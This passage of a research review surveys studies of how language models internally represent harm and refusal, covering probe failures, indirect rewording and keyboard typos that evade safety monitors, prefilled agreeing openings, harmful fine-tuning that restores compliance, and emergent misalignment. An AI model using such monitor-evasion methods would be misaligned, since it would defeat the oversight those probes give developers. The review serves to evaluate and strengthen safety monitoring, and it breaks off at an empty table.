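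The 56% figure counts a request as answered if any of thirteen layers produced an answer. The best single layer reached only 40%, barely above the baseline. Part of the increase may come from making thirteen attempts, so a comparison with thirteen ordinary answers per request would have been fairer. The researchers also applied the shortcut only to the first token of the answer. The model probably generated the rest normally from the changed opening, as it would after a prefill. Their automatic rater also counted responses that expressed willingness to answer but didn't start answering. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a refusal depends on its first token than that the earlier layers contain a finished harmful answer.

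The study mainly examined how the model represents the user. Steering the activations away from a representation of a selfish user raised the share of answered requests from 39% to 52%, while steering directly against refusal raised it only to about 42%. When the researchers inserted the steered activations into a new prompt that asked for the motive behind the request, the model described more innocent motives. A harm signal can therefore fall because the model now represents the same request as coming from someone with good intentions.

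Neither study could check what it decoded against a known truth. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) could do so in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* because they had trained the secrets into their models. One model gives advice that fits a female user but denies knowing the user's gender. The researchers mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat during training so that the narrow training would not leave unrealistically obvious traces. During the denials, both the logit lens and sparse autoencoder features at a middle layer pointed to "female", though the researchers picked the clearest examples to show this.

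In a systematic test, the researchers gave these readouts to a second model, which had to guess the secret. The readouts consistently improved its guesses, but text-only methods worked better, especially prefilling the first model's reply with a phrase such as "My secret is:". This is good evidence that a model can deny something while knowledge of it remains readable in the model's internals. However, the researchers trained the model to make this denial. Studies that compare paired models to detect hazardous concepts during refusals are closer to the case this report examines.

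### Probes that detect the form of a request

In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, Liu, He and colleagues make the strongest case that models recognise harm even when they comply. They trained small probes on the last token of the prompt at every layer of seven open models, and the best probes separated harmful from harmless prompts with up to 99% accuracy. They argue that jailbreaks often succeed because later layers override a signal present in the middle layers. They also caution that a probe can separate two classes using features that the model doesn't use to write its answer. Accuracy alone also doesn't show that those features represent harm.

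Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested what such probes learn. They trained each probe on last-token activations from one set of harmful prompts and one set of harmless prompts. On new prompts from the same two sets, accuracy was nearly always above 98%. On two unseen harmful sets, the probes caught only 0% to 43% of the prompts. They correctly classified 79% to 95% of prompts in an unseen harmless set, so the main failure was misclassifying unfamiliar harmful prompts as harmless. A badly placed threshold may explain part of this failure, since Wang and colleagues report accuracy rather than AUROC, and a probe can rank prompts fairly well even when all its scores fall on the same side of the cut-off.

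In their next experiment, they had a language model replace the harmful words in the prompts but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts still classified 63% to 92% of these harmless versions as harmful. When the researchers had the same harmless content rephrased in a different form, the probes classified 83% to 100% of it correctly on the two reported sets. The probes had apparently learned the typical form of a prompt in a harmful dataset. They also reacted to alarming words, flagging 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program.

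The training data had made this possible. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was right at least 84% of the time on the original sets, and usually more than 95%. One that used activations from the first layer, where the network has barely processed the text, was right 94% to 98% of the time. A probe trained on such data doesn't need to use a deeper representation, even if the model has one. Wang and colleagues argue that the models do have one, because the models classified at least 96.5% of prompts correctly when asked directly. But that test used the original datasets, where the wording is usually enough to classify a prompt, rather than the versions about bread.

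Other kinds of text cause the same problem. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that flagged harmless discussion of game strategy because it contained the vocabulary of real attacks.

### Explicit wording and the harm signal

The opposite test keeps the purpose of a request and changes how plainly it is worded. For *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) wrote three versions of each of 647 harmful requests: an indirect one that implies the aim, a direct one that states it and a blunt one. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 had eight attempts at each version, and answered at least once for 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones.

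To test whether an indirect request is simply a milder one, Karne had two automatic graders judge the answers against the original request. The model refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them when they were softened. Both graders found at least one harmful answer for 297 of these.

Karne also projected the model's activations onto the kind of harmfulness direction that Zhao and colleagues had introduced. For those 344 requests, the score fell from the blunt version to the one the model answered by 3.8 times the standard deviation of scores on harmless prompts. The score therefore tracked the model's behaviour quite well, but not the purpose of the request, which it would have to track if it measured recognition of harm. Probes had the same weakness. At a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary prompts, two probes flagged about 70% of the indirect requests that the model refused,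 but only a little over 20% of those it answered.

Karne used Qwen3Guard, a separate model that labels requests as safe or unsafe, to test whether explicitness itself can change a verdict. Karne first calculated the explicitness direction from half of the requests, as the average shift in activations from the indirect to the blunt version of a request. Karne then added this direction to the activations for indirect requests from the other half, without changing the text. The table shows the share that the guard flagged. A full step is the average distance between the two versions.

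| Vector added to the guard's activations | No steering | Half a step | Full step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitness direction | 0.26 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Explicitness direction with its harm component removed | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Explicitness direction learned from harmless requests | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Random direction of the same length | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.26 |

Adding a random vector of this size didn't change the guard's verdict. But adding the vector from harmless requests made the guard flag nearly everything, even though that vector was the difference between blunt and indirect ways of asking for innocent things. Much of the effect remained after the harm component was removed. However, harm may also be encoded along other directions that weren't removed. The experiment shows that a safety verdict can change even when the purpose of the request stays the same. It covers only one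 guard, so it doesn't prove that a chat model's own harm signal works this way.

After a refusal, a user may well ask again in softer words. If the harm signal then falls towards its baseline, the model may seem to have returned to a safe state when only the wording has changed. A refusal can also raise the signal if the model bluntly names what it is declining to provide, since those words are then in the context too.

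After training on harmful requests in all three wordings, the guard caught 98% of the indirect harmful requests that the chat model answers, up from 24%. But it also flagged 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording. Adding harmless requests in all three wordings to the training data reduced this to about 1%, and the guard still caught 89% of the harmful ones. A classifier seems to treat a style as evidence for a label if the style appears only under that label in training.

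### A signal that depends on the token

A probe can also miss harm because it reads the wrong part of the prompt. Many monitors read only the last token, on the assumption that attention has gathered everything relevant there. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) tested this with probes on three chat models. The probes caught about 95% of plain harmful requests, but only 72%, 87% and 64% on the three models when the same requests were placed inside jailbreak templates. Widening the probes' intermediate layer, so that they could use more of the activation, did not reliably help.

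In 279 of the missed prompts, Doda could locate the original request within the template. The same probe scored low at the last token of each prompt but high somewhere in the request. A high score at one token is weak evidence that the model detected the harm and then lost track of it, even when that token belongs to a harmful request, because harmless prompts can also produce high scores. Taking the highest score over all tokens flagged every jailbreak, but it also flagged every harmless prompt in a test set full of alarming words. In the Llama model, those harmless prompts had an average highest score of 0.998, against 0.229 at the last token.

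Doda's alternative uses the whole sequence. Two simple statistical models learn how activations typically develop from token to token, one from harmful prompts and one from harmless ones. The score for a new sequence z of T tokens is

s(z) = (1/T) × [log p_harm(z) − log p_harmless(z)]

which is positive when the sequence looks more like the harmful examples. This recovered 90% to 94% of the jailbreaks that the last-token probe had missed, and flagged 6% to 15% of the harmless prompts. Those harmless prompts were not inside jailbreak templates, however, so the method may partly detect the templates, much as a probe in an agent may detect only that text has been injected.

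Even a typing error can disturb a reading at a single token. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) found that swapping a letter for its neighbour on the keyboard rotated the activation at that token by 43° to 56°. About ten tokens later, the effect was below 15% of its original size. On Llama-3.1-8B, they made an average of 3.3 small edits per message, mostly near the end, where the probe took its reading. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless messages, the share of malicious messages caught fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. The AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so reporting it alone would have hidden most of the damage. Adding a short fixed text after the message and reading the probe there removed 95% of the loss.

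Given these results, a low probe score at the end of a refusal doesn't mean that the information is gone, because later tokens can still attend to the request. A high score at one token may also reflect just the word there. Comparing scores at several tokens after the refusal, at the same points in the harmful and the clean conversation, would show whether the difference between the two conversations persists.

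### Controls for a leftover signal

The clean conversation should match the harmful one in topic and wording as well as structure. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) shows the effect of matching topics, using pairs of requests in which one asks for help with harm and the other for legitimate work, such as deploying malware and analysing it after an attack. Harmfulness directions from five models had an AUROC of at least 0.996 on ordinary test sets, but only 0.70 to 0.86 on the main set of 70 pairs. With thresholds chosen to catch about 95% of harmful requests, the directions also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless requests in the pairs.

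The same thresholds flagged at most 1.2% of the harmless questions with alarming words that had misled Wang and colleagues' probes. A direction can therefore pass this test and still fail on closely matched requests. The harmful request scored higher than its own partner in 83% to 93% of the pairs, so the directions carried some information about harm, but differences between topics often affected the scores more. A study of leftover signals should therefore compare each conversation with its own clean counterpart rather than with one average baseline.

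Schwarz also trained new probes on matched pairs, and these reached an AUROC of 0.98 or more on held-out pairs. The activations therefore do contain the distinction, although the first probes had not learned it from ordinary training data. Text-only classifiers trained on matched pairs also did well, with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.96. In a secondary analysis of the main 70 pairs, activations gave no measurable gain over the text.

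Every probe should therefore be compared with a text-only baseline, on more than one test set. When Tsatsos used questions in which the same alarming words appeared in both classes, the probes had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, and the best text classifier had 0.73. On prompts from another source, the probes fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, and the text classifier to 0.64. In one model, the probe's lead over the text classifier shrank to 0.03. The baseline's task is even easier after a refusal, because the harmful request is still in the conversation for a text classifier to detect.

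Researchers usually test whether an effect is specific by comparing it with the effect of random directions, but Karne's steering experiment shows that this test is easy to pass. A stricter test uses directions built in the same way from harmless contrasts. Tsatsos used 38 such directions, based on features such as the length of a prompt or whether it begins with "How". A study of refusals could use the contrast between two harmless topics, such as cooking and gardening. If 30% of the harm signal remained three turns after a refusal, and 30% of the difference between cooking and gardening remained three turns after a question about one of them, the harm signal would be behaving like that of any other topic in the conversation.

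Finally, the direction has to work on text unlike its training examples. When David and colleagues left out each of their 29 datasets in turn, the AUROC of their probes fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, even without added typing errors. Thresholds transfer even less well. A threshold that caught 90% of unsafe prompts in Tsatsos's training set caught only 19% to 34% of toxic prompts from another source. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) lists further checks, including cutting harmless requests short, varying the template's length and testing on templates new to the probe.

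Researchers derive most harmfulness directions from single prompts, so the later turns of a conversation differ from the data behind those directions. Before interpreting a low score on a later turn, a researcher could insert a new harmful request at the same point and check that the score rises. If it doesn't, the direction no longer works there, and the researcher can't tell from the low score whether the model has returned to a safe state.

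## Models that refuse equally after different training

In the experiments so far, the conversation changed while the model's weights stayed the same. Developers can also correct a model by training it further (fine-tuning), which changes the weights. A model that used to comply with harmful requests may then refuse them as reliably as one that never complied. To see whether its history still matters, researchers compare the two models on the same prompts, so the matched clean baseline is a second model rather than a second conversation.

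### Two routes to the same refusal rate

Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DANGERLENS*, built such model pairs from Qwen1.5, an older family of open models, in sizes of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. They used 1,000 prompts, each with a safe answer and a harmful one. They trained one copy of each model on only the safe answers, and another on the harmful answers first and then on the same safe answers in the same order. They ran this procedure three times at each size.

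After training, both copies refused almost every harmful request. The researchers tested them on 320 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and measured the attack success rate, the share of requests that a model complies with. The average rate was at most 0.42% for either copy at any model size, or slightly more than one request in 320.

The safety training, however, made only about 16 updates to the weights, because it went through its 1,000 safe answers once, 64 at a time. The harmful training processed four examples at a time and made 250 updates. It would not be surprising if so brief a correction left a trace of the harmful training. The study also has no copy of the model that trained on 1,000 harmless answers before the safety training, so it can't separate the effect of harmful content from the effect of an extra round of training.

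### Hazardous words behind a refusal

To compare the copies internally, Yang and colleagues had them answer 800 prompts, 100 for each of eight types of hazard, such as privacy abuse and economic wrongdoing. They read the activations at the first token of every answer and 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through. At each layer, they used the Jacobian lens to turn the activation into a ranked list of vocabulary items and kept the top 20.

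A separate language model then judged every candidate word in two passes. In the first, it saw only the prompt, the type of hazard and the word, and scored from 1 to 3 how concretely the word expressed something harmful and relevant to the prompt. In the second, it gave the word one of six roles: recognising the danger, a harmful goal, a means of causing harm, a safety measure, harmless analysis, or no clear function. It did not know which copy, layer or point in the answer the word came from. A word counted as dangerous only if it scored 3 and its role was a harmful goal or a means. For one prompt and one layer, the result is

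C = (c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄) / 4

where each c is the number of dangerous words among the 20 candidates at one of the four points. The gap is C for the copy with harmful training minus C for the copy without it, averaged over prompts and over the layers between 45% and 90% of the model's depth.

In one case, the 4B copy with harmful training refused a request while "phishing" appeared in 5 of the 72 lists for that prompt. After the researchers trained this copy on 200 harmful examples, it answered the same request and used the word. They chose their cases partly because the listed word reappeared in the later answer, so the cases illustrate the readout but do not test it.

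On average, the copy with harmful training had more dangerous words at all three sizes. The gap was largest at 4B, at 0.106 words per list of 20, or about one additional word in every nine or ten lists. At the other two sizes it was about 0.07. The 4B gap peaked near the middle of the network at 0.255, which is still only about one additional word in every four lists. At 7B, the copy with harmful training had fewer dangerous words for two hazards, cyber abuse and hate and harassment.

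A small average can still reflect a real difference, but the size of this one depends heavily on how the researchers translated activations into words. They compared several methods on one training run per size:

| Method of translating activations into words | 0.5B | 4B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens fitted to each copy | 0.111 | 0.121 | 0.100 |
| One Jacobian lens, fitted to the original model, for both copies | 0.136 | 0.302 | 0.242 |
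| Logit lens | −0.006 | 0.052 | 0.035 |

With the logit lens, the gap disappears at 0.5B and shrinks by more than half at the other sizes. The shared lens is the most useful check, because fitting a separate lens to each copy could itself create a difference between them. The gap was larger with the shared lens, so separate fitting did not cause it. At 0.5B and 7B, the gap in this one run was also clearly larger than the average of all three runs, so the other two must have averaged only about 0.05.

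The additional words are harder to interpret. The judge assigned each word a role based on what it could contribute to the harmful request, without any information about how the model used it. "Phishing" counts as a means of attack even if the model represents it only to recognise what it is refusing. Human annotators checked 110 words and confirmed 107 as explicit hazards, but they assessed relevance, not roles. The count may therefore still include words that the model used only for recognition, although Yang and colleagues designed the roles to exclude them.

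The gap may also come from differences in the refusal text, since each copy wrote its own. A copy that named the hazard more often would tend to have a higher count for that reason alone. Having both copies read the same refusal would remove this difference.

### The return of harmful behaviour

Yang and colleagues then trained both copies on the harmful answers, in the same order and with the same settings, and tested them after every 200 examples. In the 4B model, the first 200 examples raised the attack success rate to 44.8% in the copy with earlier harmful training and to 32.9% in the other. Relative to their starting rates, the first copy's rate rose by 12.1 percentage points more. This difference was 6.7 points at 0.5B and 4.1 points at 7B, where single runs varied by more than that. The difference at 4B was temporary, and after 800 examples both copies complied with about 44% of requests.

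The harmful answers came from the same 1,000 that one copy had already trained on, so part of its head start may have come from relearning familiar text. The HarmBench requests were different, which shows that the effect spread beyond the training examples. New harmful examples would still have been a better test of a general tendency.

To serve as a warning, the internal gap should predict how much faster harmful behaviour returns. The 4B models had both the largest gap and the largest difference after 200 examples, but three sizes are too few to establish a relationship. The paper's appendix describes a suitable test on 400 new prompts, which relates the internal gap to the additional rise in harmful answers after 200 and 400 examples for each hazard in each run. This gives 72 observations from nine runs, but the appendix reports no coefficient or other result. The study therefore shows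 that earlier harmful training is followed by both a slightly higher word count and a faster return of harmful behaviour, but not that the higher count predicts the faster return.

Faster relearning also occurs with harmless behaviour. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) trained models towards a behaviour, then away from it, then towards it again. They started the last stage from versions that all behaved about as they had before the first stage. The longer the first stage, the faster the models learned in the last one. This happened with safe answers, broad misalignment, and positive and negative film reviews. A fast return of harmful behaviour may therefore be an ordinary effect of earlier learning, and doesn't require a special unsafe state.

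Huang and colleagues explain how two models can behave alike and still respond differently to training. Let s be the probability that a model's answer will turn out safe. Let a be the probabilities of the next token in answers that turn out safe, and u the same probabilities in answers that turn out unsafe. If a training step changes the token scores by a small amount Δz, then at that point in the answer

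change in s ≈ s(1 − s) × (a − u) · Δz

Suppose two models each give safe answers 99% of the time, and no safe answer begins with "Sure". In the first model, 90% of the unsafe answers begin with "Sure", and in the second only 10% do. A test that only counts refusals gives the same result for both models, but a training step that slightly raises the score of "Sure" lowers the probability of a safe answer nine times as fast in the first.

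Huang and colleagues inferred a difference of this kind from the speed of relearning, without measuring a and u. The difference they propose is in word probabilities, so someone who can see a model's token probabilities might be able to detect it without reading activations.

### Fragile models that pass ordinary tests

The copies of Qwen1.5 differed only slightly in their internal readings. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) deliberately created a larger hidden difference. They started with three small open models that refuse harmful requests and trained versions that still refuse in ordinary use but comply when an experimenter adds a small vector to the activations in a middle layer. They call these versions dissociated models.

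The ordinary tests did not consistently reveal a problem with the dissociated models. Of 60 direct harmful requests, the dissociated models complied with 0% to 5% and the originals with 0% to 13%. Jiang and colleagues also trained a probe on each original model to distinguish refusals from harmful answers, then applied it unchanged to the dissociated version. The probe's AUROC was almost exactly 1.0 on both.

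The probe succeeded on both models because it had learned to detect refusals, and the dissociated models do refuse. It read activations averaged over the tokens of an answer. Zhao and colleagues had found that activations at the last token of the prompt reflect whether a model will refuse. At that token, the dissociated models' activations were close to those of an openly harmful model through the middle layers. A probe there might have detected them, although the researchers needed the openly harmful model to find the relevant direction.

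To measure fragility, Jiang and colleagues propose the Latent Vulnerability Score (LVS), which relates the loss of safety to the size of the internal change that caused it. For one prompt and one layer,

LVS = max(0, S(y) − S(y′)) / (log(1 + ‖δ‖) + 0.0001)

Here δ is the change made to the activations at that layer, and ‖δ‖ is its length. The model's normal answer is y, and its answer with the change is y′. S is a harmlessness score from a separate model, which is higher for safer answers. The small constant prevents division by zero. A model's overall LVS is the median over many prompts.

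In an invented example, a change of length 10 lowers the harmlessness score from 2.0 to 0.5. The LVS is 1.5 / log(11), or about 0.63. If the same loss required a change of length 100, the LVS would be about 0.33, so a change ten times as large roughly halves the LVS. A model that already gives harmful answers has an LVS near zero because its harmlessness score can barely fall further. A low LVS is therefore reassuring only if the model's normal answers are safe.

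For each prompt, the researchers searched for a change within a fixed size limit that made the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The table compares each original model with its dissociated version. The attack in the second row used a larger limit than the one used for the LVS.

| Measure | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LVS at the targeted middle layer | 0.22 → 0.56 | 0.23 → 0.71 | 0.08 → 0.22 |
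| Harmful compliance under the strongest internal attack | 3% → 54% | 9% → 86% | 48% → 82% |
| Steps of harmful training until 80% compliance | 10 → 5 | 17 → 5 | 25 → 5 |

Random changes as large as those in the attack produced compliance on at most 12% of prompts, so the models were sensitive to particular directions rather than to disturbance in general. The evidence is weakest for Qwen, whose original version was already easy to attack. Its LVS roughly tripled, but a prompt-by-prompt comparison could not rule out a difference of zero.

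The dissociated models also became harmful faster when the researchers retrained them on examples that had not been used to build them. For these models, then, relearning of familiar text cannot fully explain the faster retraining. But Jiang and colleagues had trained the weakness into the models, so we learn little from this result about why harmful behavior returned faster in the Qwen1.5 copies.

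The ordinary tests included only 15 jailbreak prompts, too few to measure a moderate change, but a harder text-based test showed a difference between the Llama models. An automated search for text that would jailbreak them succeeded on 52% of requests for the dissociated version and 16% for the original. The search used the model's internal calculations to choose its words, so a user who sees only the answers could not have run it in this form.

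These models show that a model can refuse normally and still have a serious internal weakness, but they don't show that ordinary training produces it. Jiang and colleagues ran their tests on four released models with safety training, and only Qwen2.5-7B showed a statistically clear sign of the weakness. It complied with 16 of 60 requests after a change in the harmful direction, compared with 8 after a random change.

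### Recovery from emergent misalignment

A model can also become unsafe without any training on harmful requests. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. For example, GPT-4o gives malicious answers to general questions after training on insecure code. If further training makes its answers normal again, it behaves like a model that was never trained on insecure code, but as with the Qwen1.5 copies, the two models' internal states may still differ.

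The misaligned behaviour is easy to reverse. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps, or about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned.

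On a wider set of questions, some kinds of misbehaviour had not fully fallen back to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The researchers suggest that training on a different subject mainly stops the misalignment from spreading, and does less to undo what the model originally learned.

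They also found a sparse autoencoder feature, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, that responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The feature became more active when as little as 5% of the training data was bad, but models gave misaligned answers only once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature is therefore a useful warning about training data, but its rise in the models trained on 5% bad data did not predict misbehavior.

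A wider range of prompts can reveal misalignment that standard questions miss. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations. Its answers to the standard questions were almost never misaligned. When a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, as in a coding task, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that prompt. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

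The effect was much stronger when the harmless conversations were mixed into the bad data than when they followed it. GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions, but to 25% with the coding prompt. The standard test missed this disposition only because it did not include the coding prompt, so finding it required no access to activations.

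Such tests need a control, because a determined tester can get bad answers from many models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that adversarial prompts partly brought misalignment back in models whose fine-tuning on insecure code had stopped before misalignment became visible. These models gave bad answers at rates comparable to those of models fine-tuned on secure code, so there is little reason to attribute the answers to a trace of the insecure code.

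Asking a model how harmful it is does not reliably show how harmful its answers are. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models rated themselves as less harmful after realignment, but that the smaller models' answers remained more harmful than these ratings suggested.

*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) put Llama 3.1 through five rounds of misalignment and realignment, in one case using the same dataset for both with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. The two processes did not cancel out. With each round, the model was less unsafe after misalignment and more unsafe after realignment than it had been at the same stage of the previous round, and the scores settled between the two. Training history clearly affected behaviour, but earlier misalignment did not simply make later misalignment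 stronger.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples were enough to realign the model, and the second round of risky advice no longer made it misaligned. This at first seemed to show that realignment makes a model immune to further misalignment, which would contradict the faster relearning that Huang and colleagues observed.

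Response length mostly explained the realigned model's apparent resistance to becoming misaligned again. The safe training answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again. The effect of the length difference had looked like a lasting change in the model's values. A faster return of misalignment could also be misleading if answer lengths aren't matched.

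Rao and colleagues also looked for an internal sign of misalignment in the LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights that they trained while leaving the original model fixed. If v is a list of adapter weights at step t, they calculated

cosine of (v at step t + 5 − v at step t) and (v at step t − 5 − v at step t)

The result is −1 if the weights keep moving in a straight line and +1 if they reverse direction. Earlier work had linked a sudden turn to the start of misalignment. Rao and colleagues saw one such turn around step 200 of the first round, but the model's answers did not change at that point, and the turn did not recur in later rounds. The values rose and fell whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

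This is evidence against one proposed signature in the path of the weights during training, but it doesn't rule out a stable pattern in the activations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) found such a pattern in the same model. Nadaf had the original Qwen2.5-14B read identical answers after two introductions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. The differences in activations pointed in similar directions for four unrelated subjects, including medicine and code. Three versions of the model, trained separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice, had also shifted their activations in nearly the same direction. Their similarity was 0.90, while comparable random adapters reached 0.11.

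The reckless and careful directions exist before any bad training, so finding them in a realigned model would not show that it was once misaligned. A trace of past misalignment would have to be a difference in how active the directions are, compared with the original model on the same text. Nadaf tried to remove the pattern by editing the weights of a misaligned model, but about 97% of it re-formed inside the space that the edit had cleared. This does not show that the pattern is permanent, because the edits barely changed the weight directions through which fine-tuning had created the misalignment. Nadaf also did not test models realigned by harmless retraining, so the results do not show how such retraining affects the pattern.

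## What happens inside the model as it continues a response

A model's activations keep changing as it writes an answer, whatever training it has had. If activations from the first few tokens predicted whether the rest of the answer would be harmful, a monitor could stop a harmful answer before the model wrote the rest. Several studies from 2026 measured these early activations, mostly in answers with a forced opening or in models that reason before they answer.

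### The pull of the opening words

The probability that a model gives to an answer of n tokens is a product:

P(answer) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × … × P(token n | prompt, tokens 1 to n − 1)

The probability of each token depends on everything already written, so a response tends to continue the way it began. Models learn this pattern from ordinary text, where "I'm sorry, but" usually leads to a refusal and an agreement usually leads to help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model opens 95% of its answers to a harmful request with a refusal. It goes on to refuse in 99% of those answers, but in only 10% of the answers that open with an agreement. Overall it refuses in 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.10 of cases, or about 95%. If someone prefills the response with an agreeing opening, the refusal rate falls to 10%, although the model and the request are the same.

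Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, measured what happens inside models as they continue a response. The study builds on Qi and colleagues' (2025) argument that safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of an answer. Kwon took four small chat models from three families, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and prefilled their answers with a short agreeing phrase. Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 100% to 3%, and the other three models refused at most 5%. Two larger models refused somewhat more often, at 24% for the one with 7 billion parameters and 15% for the one with 14 billion.

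A probe at the last token of the prompt gave an average harm score of 0.91 to 0.98 to the requests that the four small models now answered, compared with 0.04 to 0.12 for harmless prompts. Kwon points out that the prefill could not have changed these scores, because it comes after the prompt. The result is still informative because the models complied with requests that they represented as clearly harmful.

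The reading at the prompt therefore does little to predict the answer when the forced opening is strong. Kwon also tried a weaker opening, after which the model refused 41 requests and complied with 29. In this case the harm score helped distinguish the two groups, with an AUROC of 0.63 in a middle layer and 0.72 in the best layer. Prompt length and the number of alarming words predicted refusal no better than guessing. Because the test used only 70 prompts, this is moderate evidence that a stronger harm signal makes a refusal more likely.

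### Adding the harm signal early and late

Kwon then tested where in the answer a stronger harm signal would bring the refusal back. For 100 harmful requests, Kwon added the harm direction to Qwen2.5-1.5B's activations in one middle layer, at different positions, while the model continued from the agreeing phrase.

| Positions that received the harm signal | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
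| Whole response | 41% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Onset token only | 9% |

The "response" in this experiment consists of just the forced phrase and the next 18 tokens, so the second half starts after the model has written only about seven tokens of its own. In a follow-up, Kwon added the signal only to the tokens that the model generated, not to the forced phrase, and at most 3% of answers became refusals. The early half therefore seems to matter largely because it contains the forced words.

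Adding any large vector can disturb a model, so Kwon compared the harm direction with 24 random directions of the same length. The refusal rate was 48% with the harm direction and averaged 14% with the random ones, which ranged from 0% to 60%. When Kwon calculated the harm direction from one set of requests and tested it on another, the rates were 42% and 13%. The harm direction also made the model refuse 12% of harmless requests. So the effect is partly specific to harm, but up to half of it could come from disturbance alone.

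Replacing the whole activation at the start of the answer with an average from harmful prompts restored refusal to 100%, but so did the control, an average from harmless prompts. Both replacements broke the continuation and the model defaulted to refusing, so the result doesn't show that a harmfulness signal restored refusal.

A vector with more information in it raised refusal more than the harm direction did. Kwon averaged the model's activations early in its normal refusals, did the same for its prefilled answers, and added the difference between the two averages to new prefilled answers. Adding this vector to the first half of the response raised refusal to 74%, and adding it to the whole response raised refusal to 78%. A random vector of the same length had no effect. In Phi-3-mini, refusal was 69% when the vector was added to the first half, compared with 2% for the random vector. The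 vector comes from text in which the model is already refusing, so it probably pushes the model towards the next words of a refusal as well as carrying any judgement of harm.

### Two signals during a forced opening

These experiments show what an added signal can do, but not how the model's own signals develop. *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026), a study from November, followed those signals from token to token. It used the Jacobian lens to turn lists of words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" into directions for harmfulness and refusal, and scored each activation by how many standard deviations it lay above the average for harmless conversations. The table shows the average scores for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B over 572 answers that all began with the same forced opening. Of these, 383 turned out harmful and 189 did not.

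| Signal | Outcome | Start of the opening | End of the opening | Model's own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Harmful | 1.57 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Refusal | Not harmful | 2.16 | 1.66 | 1.58 |
| Harmfulness | Harmful | 1.55 | 1.30 | 1.15 |
| Harmfulness | Not harmful | 1.56 | 1.57 | 1.80 |

In the answers that turned out harmful, the refusal signal fell almost to the harmless baseline, while the harm signal remained well above it. The last column partly reflects the outcome itself, since a model that is refusing also writes the words of a refusal. The end of the opening is a better test of prediction, because the model has not yet written anything. There, the refusal signal was 0.94 lower before harmful answers than before safe ones, or about one standard deviation of the safe group's scores. The signal therefore helps predict the answer, but the two groups overlap.

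Just before the forced opening, the harm signal averaged 3.80 for the requests that later got a harmful answer and 3.38 for the others. A stronger signal was slightly associated with compliance here, whereas in Kwon's 70 prompts it was associated with refusal. Neither result supports using the signal's strength alone to predict whether a model will comply.

Yang and colleagues conclude that refusal weakens faster than harmfulness, which is true from the first forced token onwards. But when measured from just before the opening, the two signals fell by similar amounts in the answers that stayed safe, 1.89 for refusal and 1.81 for harmfulness. Nearly all of the fall in harmfulness came at the first forced token. Scores before and after that point use different baselines, which may explain part of the fall.

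The words at a position can also lower a score without any change in the model's readiness to refuse. Kwon projected the activation at the start of the answer onto the harm direction and got 2.80 when the model was free to refuse and 0.22 under the agreeing phrase. Forcing an opening about a fun fact onto the same harmful requests gave an even lower value of −0.82, so the drop under the agreeing phrase may come from the forced words rather than a loss of the signal. The comparison between harmful and safe answers in the table avoids this problem because all 572 answers contain the same forced words.

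Yang and colleagues also tested whether raising the refusal signal changes the answers, using Llama-3.1-8B and three other models that Kwon had not studied. Their method, J-Anchor, measures both signals before the forced opening and does not intervene if the request looks harmless. Otherwise, it pushes the activations towards refusal whenever the refusal signal drops too low. The table gives the share of 313 harmful requests that led to a harmful continuation, first after a short forced opening and then after one of 500 tokens.

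| Intervention | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
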